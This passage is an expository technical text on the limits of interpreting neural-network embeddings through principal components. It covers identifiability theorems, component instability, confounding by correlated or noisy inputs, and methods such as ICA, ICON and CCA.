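Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a list of $M$ learned weights for answer $y$. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose answers are the possible next words or word pieces.

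The theorem needs a diversity condition. There must be $M$ pairs of answers for which the differences $g(y_A) - g(y_B)$ are linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes to satisfy it. If two models of this form satisfy the condition and give equal probabilities for every input, then their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map:

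$$f'(x) = A f^*(x), \quad \text{with the same } A \text{ for every } x.$$

This property is called linear identifiability, and the proof is short. Equal probabilities imply equal ratios $p(y_A \mid x)/p(y_B \mid x)$ for any two answers. The denominators cancel in each ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\left(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)\right)^\top f'(x) = \left(g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B)\right)^\top f^*(x).$$

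Each pair of answers gives one such equation. For $M$ pairs, the differences form the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L^*$, and the equations become $L'^\top f'(x) = L^{*\top} f^*(x)$. The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, so $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^{*\top} f^*(x)$, and the matrix multiplying $f^*(x)$ does not depend on $x$.

Within this family, equal predictions determine the embedding only up to an invertible map. Such a map can change which principal component comes first, so the predictions alone do not determine the components.

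The theorem does not apply to the Dutch network. For an embedding of 16 numbers, its condition requires at least 17 possible answers, and there are only two. Two answers give one equation per child, $\beta' \cdot h' = \beta \cdot h$ (ignoring any constant term), which determines only the predicted log-odds. The other fifteen dimensions could differ between two networks in any way, linear or not. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such cases. It shows that equal predictions make two embeddings linearly related only after projection onto the directions that affect the predictions. The number of those directions, which the paper calls the model's effective complexity, is one for the Dutch network. The theorem therefore does not explain why the first component is stable across the three Dutch networks, unless that component is close to the log-odds.

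Another limitation is that separately trained networks never give exactly equal predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar embeddings. In their construction, each answer has its own cluster of embeddings, and a second model has the same clusters in a shuffled arrangement, with the vectors $g(y)$ shuffled to match. As the vectors $g(y)$ grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. The embeddings do not change, and no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. They also found networks with similar accuracy but dissimilar embeddings among those they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

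*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models' embeddings are nearly linearly related if their logits, the values $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before conversion to probabilities, differ little on average. The result requires the logits to vary in as many directions as the embedding has coordinates. Small differences in probability imply small differences in logits only if no probability is very low. When the lowest probability is $\tau$, the squared logit distance can be up to $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For $\tau = 0.001$ that factor is about 190,000, so in practice a small divergence guarantees little about the logits.

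The experiments by Roeder and colleagues are more encouraging. They measured linear similarity by the average canonical correlation between two embeddings, which is 1 when each is a linear function of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-dimensional embedding, the average was close to 1 for separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with a different training task, similarity rose with more training, more data and wider networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, compared on about 2,000 sentences, the last layer was much more similar than three earlier layers. The theorem covers the last layer but not the earlier ones. These results don't show that the principal components agree, because stretching an embedding can reorder its components without changing the canonical correlation.

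### What survives an invertible map

Some of the quantities that analysts report do not depend on $A$:

| Quantity | Same after any invertible map? | Same after a rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting an input variable by regression on the whole embedding | yes | yes |
| Canonical correlations between the embedding and a set of variables | yes | yes |
| Angles and relative distances between embeddings | no | yes |
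| Variance shares and order of components | no | yes, if unstandardised |
| Correlation of one component with an input variable | no | yes, if unstandardised (apart from sign) |

The first row holds because a regression can absorb the map into its coefficients. If $b^\top h$ is the best linear prediction of income from $h$, then $(A^{-\top}b)^\top Ah$ is the same prediction from $Ah$. The map therefore doesn't change whether the whole embedding contains linearly decodable information about income, although it can change whether income belongs to the largest component. A regression with a penalty on large coefficients can give different predictions from $h$ and $Ah$, because the map changes the size of the coefficients.

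Any invertible linear map of the AlphaEarth satellite embedding would leave Van der Plas and colleagues' canonical correlations unchanged. However, a suitable map could change their count of effective dimensions to any value from just above 1 to 64, because that count is calculated from the eigenvalues.

Even linear decodability can be lost when networks are only approximately equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues trained smaller "student" networks to copy a teacher's probabilities, and image properties that were linearly decodable from the teacher's embedding were much harder to decode from the students'. These properties were easier to decode from students that copied the teacher's logits.

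### Signs, ties and the choice of sample

Even for one fixed network, the components are not fully determined, because the sign of each is arbitrary. If two eigenvalues are equal, so are the directions of their components within the plane they span. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, call the second case a rotational indeterminacy. For example, when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated and have the same variance, every direction in their plane has that variance too, so the software returns one of infinitely many perpendicular pairs.

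Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties have much the same effect, because a small change in the data can reverse the order of the components or rotate their axes. Climate scientists have good data on this because they run the same climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives many samples from one known system. They apply PCA to maps of quantities such as sea-level air pressure. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens to the components.

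In a reconstruction of observed winters over the North Atlantic, the second component explains 14.9% of the variance and the third 11.5%. The two patterns appear in the same order in one run of a climate model but swap in another run of the same model. Two patterns in the Southern Hemisphere differ by only about one percentage point in the variance they explain. Shields and colleagues counted how often these two swap in 17 sets of simulations, and the rate ranged from 0% to 93%. Subtracting the average of all runs removes the response to outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, that the runs share. This cut the swap rate in one model from 53% to 3% but raised it in another from 15% to 32%. According to the review, these percentages depend heavily on which runs are included.

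Lower components were also less stable over time. The review computed components for sixteen overlapping 100-year windows in each of three simulations and compared the patterns from every pair of windows. In each simulation, at least 88% of the pairs correlated above 0.8 for the first component, compared with between 30% and 44% for the third.

North's rule of thumb, a common check, puts the sampling error of an eigenvalue $\lambda$ at about $\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ independent observations. If the gap to the next eigenvalue is no larger than this error, the sample is too small to separate the two components. In the Parkinson's disease example, with 33 participants, the error is about 25% of each eigenvalue. The fourth and fifth components explain 7.0% and 5.4% of the variance. This gap of 1.6 percentage points is smaller than the fourth component's error of about 1.7, so their directions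 should not be interpreted separately. In the Dutch example, with 188,011 children, the error is about 0.3% and the first two components are far apart, so sampling noise is not a serious concern for them, even though classmates are not independent observations.

A larger sample doesn't help if the analyst chooses the mix of cases in it. The best-known criticism of this kind comes from genetics, where researchers plot people by their first two components and treat closeness on the plot as evidence of shared ancestry. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, tested twelve common uses of such plots on human data and on a toy model made of colours, where the true relationships are known. Elhaik concluded that the results can be artifacts of the data and that an analyst can easily manipulate them. For example, Elhaik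 argues that the choice of samples alone can place a group between two others, a position researchers often take as strong evidence of mixed ancestry.

The principal axes depend on the proportions of different items in the sample, even when the description of each item stays the same. Suppose every item is pure red, green or blue and is described by its amounts of those three colours, so that a red item is $(1,0,0)$. If 45% of the items are red, 45% green and 10% blue, the first component separates red from green and has 77% of the variance. If 10% are red, 45% green and 45% blue, the first component separates green from blue, again with 77%. With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components have equal variance.

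In a response to Elhaik on GitHub, the user dshriner reworks Elhaik's colour model with code that separates finding the uncorrelated axes from dropping some of them. The first step is only a rotation, so it preserves every distance between points. Distances become distorted only when the analyst drops components that still have some variance. In the three-colour example, two components account for all the variance, so a plot of them shows the distances correctly whatever the sample. This is a fair defence of PCA for drawing maps, but it doesn't help an analyst name the axes, because their directions change with the sample even when all of them are kept.

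The same applies to a trained network. Only 4.3% of the Dutch children were in special education. A difference between two groups adds variance along a direction in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share in one group. If half the children in the sample were in special education, this variance would be about six times as large, and special education could move up the table.

### Two nearly unrelated inputs

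Correlated inputs cause a further problem, which a two-input case shows. Suppose an embedding copies two standardised inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with correlation $r$ above zero. The covariance matrix is the one from the earlier worked example, with $r$ in place of 0.95, so the first eigenvector is again $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and its eigenvalue is $1+r$. The first component is therefore proportional to the sum of the two inputs, however small $r$ is. Its share of the variance is $(1+r)/2$. Its covariance with either input is $(1+r)/\sqrt2$, and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{1+r}$, gives a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$.

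At $r = 0.02$ the two inputs share 0.04% of their variance and are practically unrelated, yet the first component still has a correlation of 0.71 with both. An analyst might conclude from this correlation that the network had combined the inputs into a common factor, when it had only copied them. The analyst could catch this mistake here by checking the variance share, because the first component's 51% means it explains barely more variance than the second.

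If $r$ is slightly negative, the first component is the difference of the inputs instead. In a sample of 2,500, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02. When the true value is 0.02, about one sample in six will therefore have a negative correlation, and so a different first component.

The pattern is more stable with more inputs. When all the correlations in a set of variables are positive, the first component's weights all have the same sign, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices. For $m$ standardised inputs whose pairwise correlations all equal $r$, the first component's share of the variance is $(1+(m-1)r)/m$, and its correlation with each input is the square root of that share. Ten inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.2 therefore give a first component that correlates at 0.53 with each of them. That is as high as the largest correlation with a measured variable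 in the Dutch table, and it arises without any computation by the network.

### When training makes the axes reproducible

The argument so far has treated $A$ as a free choice. But training produces one particular embedding, and several results show that ordinary training methods can greatly narrow the possible choices of $A$.

The clearest results come from linear autoencoders, which compress an input into $k$ numbers with one matrix, $W_1$, and reconstruct it with another, $W_2$. The best reconstruction uses the space spanned by the first $k$ principal components of the input data. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that training without regularization finds this space but not the individual components, because $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ reconstruct the data equally well for any invertible matrix $A$.

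Adding $L_2$ regularisation, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, changes this. In the simplest case each matrix is a single number, and perfect reconstruction requires $w_2w_1 = 1$. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both satisfy this, but their squared weights sum to 2 and 100.01, so the penalty is much smaller for the first. In higher dimensions the penalty rules out stretching in the same way, but it leaves rotations free because they don't change the sum of squares. Kunin and colleagues prove that a standard matrix factorisation of the decoder $W_2$ then recovers the principal directions. They began the work after an earlier paper had reported this recovery as a general fact about linear autoencoders. They noticed that its code included the penalty, and the paper's author withdrew the theorem.

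Nested dropout is another training method that removes the rotation. At each training step, it switches off every hidden unit after a randomly chosen position, so the first unit is active most often and has to hold the most useful information. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) proves that, if the directions must also be perpendicular and of length 1, the only solution is the principal components in order. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) extends the idea to sparse autoencoders, which have many hidden units but use only a few for any one input.

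Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, get the same ordering by penalising some hidden units more than others, so that the directions with the most variance go to the units with the smallest penalty. Training soon finds the right space but takes a very long time to rotate the axes into place, and the delay worsens as the number of hidden units grows. The reconstruction error hardly changes during this rotation, so someone who stopped training when the error levelled off would probably have the wrong axes without knowing it.

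Linear variational autoencoders can recover the individual principal components without an ordering penalty. A variational autoencoder represents each input by a probability distribution over the hidden coordinates, usually one in which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the distribution the encoder should ideally match has uncorrelated coordinates only if the decoder's columns are perpendicular. Any other rotation gives a worse match and so a worse value of the training objective. At the best solution, the decoder's columns are the principal components of the data, up to scale, provided the eigenvalues are distinct.

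In all these autoencoders, the recovered axes are principal components of the input data. For example, an unstandardised PCA of an $L_2$-regularised linear autoencoder's embedding returns the same components as a PCA of the raw inputs, with slightly smaller variances. The axes are reproducible, but an analyst can learn nothing about the network from them that could not be learned from the inputs alone.

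Braun and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks that predict an outcome and have one hidden layer. Among the best-fitting solutions, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same embedding up to rotation, so unstandardised PCA gives the same components for each. Their embedding also has no more dimensions than the task requires. If the output is a single number, the embedding varies along one line, and its only component is the prediction itself. The Dutch network is non-linear and has more than one sizeable component, so the result doesn't apply exactly, but it is another reason to suspect that a dominant first component in a network with one output is mostly the output.

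Random noise in training may have a similar effect even with no explicit penalty. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that this randomness makes training favour some equally good solutions over others, and that it removes continuous freedoms such as stretching but leaves discrete ones such as swapping two units. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyse this effect in chains of linear layers, approximating it by a small penalty on the size of the gradients. Almost none of the best-fitting solutions have matching embeddings, but those that also minimise the penalty all match up to rotation and overall scale, even across networks of different depth and width. The proof requires prediction errors that are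 independent of the input, which is unlikely with real data, and the paper lists at least six ways the result can fail.

These results make it less surprising that separately trained networks often agree, as the Dutch ones did on their first component. But the axes on which they agree depend on which solutions training favours. Braun and colleagues also consider solutions that minimise the size of the embedding together with the readout weights, instead of all the weights. These solutions also have a unique embedding up to rotation, but a different one. In their example, where the task is to place items in a hierarchy, this embedding reflects only the hierarchy, whereas the embedding with the smallest weights also reflects similarities between the raw inputs. Two teams whose networks make the same predictions on the training data could therefore find different components, even if each team's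 components are perfectly reproducible. So agreement across training runs is only weak evidence that a component is a natural unit of the model.

### Rotation and independent component analysis

An old way to look for better axes than those PCA returns is to keep the first few components and rotate them within the space they span, usually until each has large weights on a few coordinates and small weights on the rest. Rotation preserves the total variance these components explain but divides it differently among them. Shields and colleagues report that rotated components are easier to interpret on climate maps because they tend to be confined to one region. They also note that the choice of rotation is subjective and that the rotated components are no longer orthogonal.

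Rotation of this kind is less useful for embeddings. A climate pattern with large weights in a few places is easy to describe because the places have names, but a component with large weights on coordinates 3 and 7 of an embedding is no easier to describe than any other, unless there is reason to think individual coordinates are meaningful.

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes by statistical independence instead of variance. It assumes that the embedding is a linear mixture of independent hidden sources, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, two independent sources might each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Their sum and difference are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA cannot distinguish them from the sources. But the sum and difference are not independent, because whenever one is non-zero the other is zero. ICA uses this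 dependence to find the original sources.

ICA can recover all the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian. The sum and difference of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance are also independent, so independence can't distinguish the original sources from these mixtures. When its assumptions hold, ICA recovers the sources up to their sign, scale and order.

This gives ICA an advantage over PCA. If $h$ is a linear mixture of independent sources, then so is $Ah$, with the same sources. In the example with variances 9 and 1, ICA would return $h_1$ and $h_2$ for both networks, provided they are independent and not both Gaussian. But it can't rank the sources by variance. As Kanavati and colleagues explain, ICA normally begins by rescaling the data to equal variance in every direction, and the sources' own variances cannot be recovered afterwards. This step also amplifies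 any direction that contains only noise. Their method, σ-PCA, orders components by variance and uses independence to separate those with equal variances, but it looks only for perpendicular directions, so its results, unlike ICA's, can depend on $A$.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy with social data. Household income, parents' degrees and neighbourhood are correlated, so ICA could not return them as its components even if a network represented each of them separately and perfectly. It would return other directions, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible, and the analyst would again have to name them by their correlations with the inputs.

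## What a correlation between a component and an input can establish

Analysts name whichever axes they choose by correlating the scores on those axes with input variables. Because inputs are correlated with one another, a score that correlates with one input will usually correlate with others too, including some that the network ignores.

### An input the network ignores

Suppose a component's score $t$ depends on parental education, $x_1$, and not on household income, $x_2$. All three are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. Education has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and 0.8 with income, so that

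$$t = 0.6\,x_1 + e, \qquad x_2 = 0.8\,x_1 + u.$$

Here $e$ is everything else that affects the score, and $u$ is everything else that affects income. We assume that both are unrelated to education and to each other. The correlation between score and income is the average of the product $t\,x_2$. Every term containing $e$ or $u$ averages to zero, which leaves $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. In a table of correlations, income would look almost as important as education, although the network does not use it.

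Partial correlation is the usual remedy. It subtracts from the score and from income whatever education predicts linearly, and correlates what is left:

$$r(t, x_2 \mid x_1) = \frac{r(t,x_2) - r(t,x_1)\,r(x_1,x_2)}{\sqrt{1-r(t,x_1)^2}\,\sqrt{1-r(x_1,x_2)^2}} = \frac{0.48 - 0.6\times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.6} = 0.$$

A multiple regression of the score on both inputs agrees, with coefficients of 0.6 for education and 0 for income.

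The adjustment works here because the data include an exact measure of education and all the relationships are linear. If education were missing from the data, the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the remaining correlation of 0.48. A table of one-at-a-time correlations, like the one from Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues, can't show whether a network uses all of the correlated variables or only one.

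### An input measured with error

Now suppose the analyst has only a noisy measure of education, $x_1'$, with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variance comes from education and half from random error. Its correlation with any other variable is then the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. Its correlation with the score falls from 0.6 to 0.42, and its correlation with income falls from 0.8 to 0.57. Income's correlation with the score is still 0.48, which is now the highest in the table.

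Adjusting for the noisy measure no longer removes income:

$$r(t, x_2 \mid x_1') = \frac{0.48 - 0.424 \times 0.566}{\sqrt{1-0.18}\,\sqrt{1-0.32}} = \frac{0.24}{0.747} = 0.32.$$

Holding $x_1'$ fixed doesn't hold education fixed, and income still carries information about the part of education that varies. Adjusting for income instead is more misleading, because the partial correlation of $x_1'$ is then only 0.21. Both the simple and the adjusted correlations are higher for income, which the network ignores.

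The size of the error depends on the reliability:

| Reliability of the education measure | Its correlation with the score | Partial correlation of the unused variable, income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

The derivation follows Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), who prove in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that when only the confounder has measurement error, as here, the spurious partial correlation always shrinks as the measure improves. They were responding to Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), who found in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, which might suggest that a mediocre measure is worse than a useless one. Zoh and colleagues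 trace that pattern to the assumption that both variables are equally unreliable.

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, leaves a significant correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious association 92% of the time.

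Any gap between the analyst's variable and the quantity the neural network computed acts like measurement error. There is no measurement error in this sense if the analyst correlates the network's score with the same numbers the network received, because the score is an exact function of them. But analysts often use other variables. The Dutch table, for example, correlates components with the researchers' own summaries, and the summary of neighbours' education covers only the neighbours whose education the registers record. With images or text, the variables are often labels that people added afterwards.

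Noise in the network's own inputs can change which input the network relies on most. Suppose a network must predict an outcome $t$ from $x_1'$, a noisy measure of education, and $x_2$, income. The best linear prediction gives education a weight of 0.22 and income a weight of 0.35. A well-trained network would therefore rely more on income, even though income has no effect of its own on the outcome. Showing that the network uses income would not establish that income affects the outcome.

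If the analyst knows the reliability, dividing 0.42 and 0.57 by 0.71 restores the true correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the partial correlation returns to zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build this correction into the regression, provided the models' assumptions hold. If the reliability is unknown, the analyst can try a range of values and report the value at which the association disappears. These corrections don't help with a confounder that is missing from the data.

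### Dividing the credit between correlated inputs

Squared correlations show how much of a component each input accounts for only when the inputs are uncorrelated, as *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) notes. In the exact version of the example, education alone explains 36% of the score's variance and income alone explains 23%, but together they explain 36%, not the sum of 59%.

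With the noisy measure, $x_1'$ and income together explain 26.5% of the variance. Dropping $x_1'$ from the regression lowers this by 3.4 percentage points, and dropping income lowers it by 8.5. These are their unique contributions (squared semi-partial correlations). The other 14.6 points are shared, because either variable could account for them. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a similar result from a simulation, where about half of the explained variance could not be assigned to single inputs even when their correlations were moderate.

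There are several rules for dividing the shared part, and they disagree. The entries below are percentages of the score's variance:

| Rule | Education (exact) | Income | Education (noisy) | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 36.0 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Unique contribution | 13.0 | 0 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Ordered, education first | 36.0 | 0 | 18.0 | 8.5 |
| Ordered, income first | 13.0 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 23.0 |
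| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 24.5 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 15.8 |

Sequential, or Type I, sums of squares are calculated by adding the variables to a regression one at a time, in a chosen order, and attributing to each the improvement in fit when it is added. If two variables explain some of the same variation, that shared part is attributed to the one added first.

Each rule has problems even with exact data. Unique contributions correctly assign no credit to income, but they also cut education from 36% to 13%. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes the same effect for measures based on leaving a variable out, since removing a variable has little effect when correlated variables already carry its information. Shapley sharing is symmetrical, but it assigns a third of the credit to an input that has no effect. *Measuring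 Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) rejects a related Shapley measure for this reason.

A better formula can't solve this problem, because different networks can produce the same correlations. In the noisy case, the correlations 0.42, 0.48 and 0.57 could come from a network that uses only true education or from one that receives $x_1'$ and $x_2$ and weights them at 0.22 and 0.35. Any rule that uses only these correlations must give both networks the same division, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

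A regression on all the inputs still shows how much they explain together, but its individual coefficients are less reliable. A correlation of $r$ between two inputs multiplies the sampling variance of their coefficients by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 2.8 at $r = 0.8$ and 50 at $r = 0.99$. More data makes up for this loss of precision, but not for measurement error.

### ICON, a method with a stated convention

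One honest response is to choose a rule and state it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for checking whether a network relies on shortcuts, such as a scanner setting that happens to correlate with a diagnosis.

ICON uses partial least squares rather than principal components. It finds a weighted sum of the layer's coordinates and a weighted sum of the known variables, including the outcome, that have the largest possible covariance. It then subtracts what the first sum explains from the coordinates and what the second explains from the variables, and searches for another pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Within each pair, it ranks the variables by their squared weights and applies the ordered rule, which assigns the variable with the largest weight all the variance it shares with weaker ones. The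 variance that the variables can't explain is a separate share, and the shares add up to 100%.

Rane and colleagues chose this convention to avoid false positives, and their tests suggest that it works. They trained 90 networks on simulated images and defined 100 variables, 85 of which had no influence on the images. To find each variable's true importance, they changed it in the simulation and measured how the layer responded. They scored each method's error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement). At two internal layers, ICON's median errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative at each. At the final output, which is a single number, unique contributions did slightly better than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant variables rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that squared correlations assigned to the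 irrelevant variables grew at least eightfold, while the importance that ICON assigned to them grew by at most a fifth.

Measures that consider one variable at a time can be misleading. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, employment status was the variable that could best be predicted from the output, apart from age, presumably because older people are more often retired. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and essentially none to employment status. A separate test found no significant link between employment status and the output once age and the other tested variables were held fixed.

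In the education and income example, ICON's rule gives the right answer when the education measure is exact. With a single score, the weights are proportional to the correlations, so the rule credits education (0.60) first and income gets nothing. But with the noisy measure, income (0.48) outranks education (0.42). ICON would then credit income, which the network doesn't use, with 23.0% and education, which it does use, with 3.4%, the worst division in the table. The simulation used exact values of the variables, so it didn't test this case. The rule can also give too little credit to an input the network uses if a correlated input has a slightly larger weight.

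ICON also measures shares of the embedding's variance, so the invertible maps that reorder principal components can change those shares without changing any prediction. Rane and colleagues note that the method assumes linear relationships, and that its results need confirming with other tests because it only observes the network. They ran such a test on a network that seemed to detect binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

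### Canonical correlation analysis as an alternative

PCA chooses directions using the embeddings alone, whereas canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which van der Plas and colleagues applied to satellite embeddings, also uses the input variables. CCA chooses weights $a$ for the embedding $h$ and $b$ for the variables $x$ to maximise the correlation $r(a^\top h,\; b^\top x)$, then finds further pairs of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With only one input variable, CCA is the same as regressing that variable on the whole embedding.

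CCA can find information that the PCA table misses because it lies in a direction with little variance, as class size did in the two-coordinate example. But the directions CCA finds may account for very little of the embedding's variance, and a strong canonical correlation is no better evidence than any other correlation that the model uses the information. The weights $b$ are also hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, because shifting weight between variables that nearly duplicate one another hardly changes the fit.

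CCA also overfits easily, because it searches over two sets of weights at once. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on simulated data with known answers. For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 observations per variable, counting the variables on both sides. A typical study linking brain scans to behaviour has about 5. Across 100 published analyses, the number of observations per variable alone predicted the reported correlation with an $R^2$ of 0.83, which suggests that many of those correlations mostly reflect sample size. By this standard, comparing an embedding of 16 numbers with a list of 40 variables would take about 2,800 observations, which is easy to reach with the Dutch registers but hard with a small set of prompts.

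ICON uses partial least squares. Helmer and colleagues found that in small samples, the weights it produces are biased towards the first principal component. These weights can be similar from one sample to the next and still be wrong, so agreement between samples isn't enough to validate them.

For language models, the input variables can be the frequencies of thousands of words. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, used 3,000 newsgroup posts, embeddings of 750 numbers and the frequencies of 1,000 words. With random data of that size, ordinary CCA would give a first correlation of about 0.91. Their version adds a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, and they test it on posts it wasn't fitted to. The directions it found were fairly easy to interpret. One separated "windows" and "graphics" from "disk" and "scsi", and another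 separated posts about guns and general policy from posts about the Middle East.

Such lists need care because, when two words usually appear together, a penalty of this kind may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Some faster methods avoid the difficulty by assuming that the variables on each side are uncorrelated. Wu and colleagues found that on highly correlated gene data, which violate this assumption, one popular method returned two supposedly separate directions whose scores correlated above 0.90.

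### What a low correlation can hide

A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a relationship completely. Suppose a score equals the square of an input, $t = x^2$, and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The input determines the score exactly, but each positive value of $x$ has the same score as its negative. The covariance is the average of $x^3$, which is zero, so the correlation is also zero.

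A component can depend on an input without correlating with it. For example, a network might plausibly compute how far a class is from the usual size, whether larger or smaller. The correlation also depends on the sample. If $x$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the correlation between $x$ and $x^2$ is 0, but if $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is 0.97. Two analysts could therefore study the same network with different inputs, and one would name the component after $x$ while the other would find no correlation.

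Linear adjustment fails here in the same way. Suppose another variable marks the cases where $x$ is close to −1 or 1. It will correlate strongly with the score, and adjusting for $x$ will not weaken that correlation, because $x$ has no linear relationship with either that variable or the score. Plotting the scores against each input, or adding squared terms to the regression, would reveal this pattern, but no short list of extra terms covers every possible curve.

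An input can also be weakly correlated with many components. If it has a correlation of 0.25 with each of sixteen components, the squared correlations add up to $16 \times 0.25^2 = 1$, and the embedding determines that input perfectly. A table that lists only correlations above 0.3, as the Dutch one roughly does, would omit that input. An analyst has to test the whole embedding, preferably with a non-linear method as well, before claiming that it lacks information about an input.

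### Many variables, small samples and very large ones

The more variables an analyst tests, the more of them will correlate with a component by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, sixty tests of unrelated variables yield three false findings on average, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calculates for its own analysis. Testing forty variables against three components takes 120 tests, which at the same rate yield about six false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding in $m$ tests is $1 - 0.95^m$, or 64% for twenty tests.

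Input variables are not independent, so chance correlations with a component tend to come in groups. A component that correlates with income by chance in one sample will probably also correlate with education and neighbourhood. This dependence doesn't change the average number of false findings, but they may all fit one interpretation, which makes them more convincing than scattered ones.

Two corrections for multiple tests are common. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of the reported findings. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its position in the list and $m$ is the number of tests, and reports everything up to that point.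 *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) favors limiting this expected share because doing so misses fewer real effects. Both methods require counting every variable the analyst tried, including any left out of the published table.

Chance can produce larger correlations in smaller samples. In a sample of size $n$, correlations between unrelated variables vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. For 85 inputs the standard deviation is 0.11, and the largest of 120 independent correlations would typically be around 0.3. For the 188,011 Dutch children, the largest would typically be less than 0.01, so chance can't explain any entry in their table.

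With samples that large, statistical significance is uninformative because even negligible correlations pass the test, as some did in the fungal study. Measurement error makes this worse. In the education and income example, a measure with an excellent reliability of 0.9 left a spurious partial correlation of 0.09, which is about 39 standard errors from zero with 188,011 observations. Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples generally make such false positives more likely. With both measures at a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 9% in one scenario with 300 people and 25% in another with 30,000, although correlations were weaker in the second. Analysts of large datasets therefore learn more from the size of a correlation and from asking how much measurement error would produce it.

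A significance test can only rule out that the score and the input are unrelated, which is rarely the explanation to worry about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish, argues that researchers should test an explanation of a network against specific alternatives. For a table of components, these include that the network merely copied its correlated inputs, and that a network with random weights would give the same table.

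### Patterns in the data that the network never uses

Even with exact measurements, every relevant input and unlimited data, a component might describe the data better than it describes the network. Embeddings are calculated from inputs, so they carry over patterns among the inputs whether or not the network uses those patterns. Some interpretability researchers conclude that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA, are likely to find features of the activations rather than of the model.

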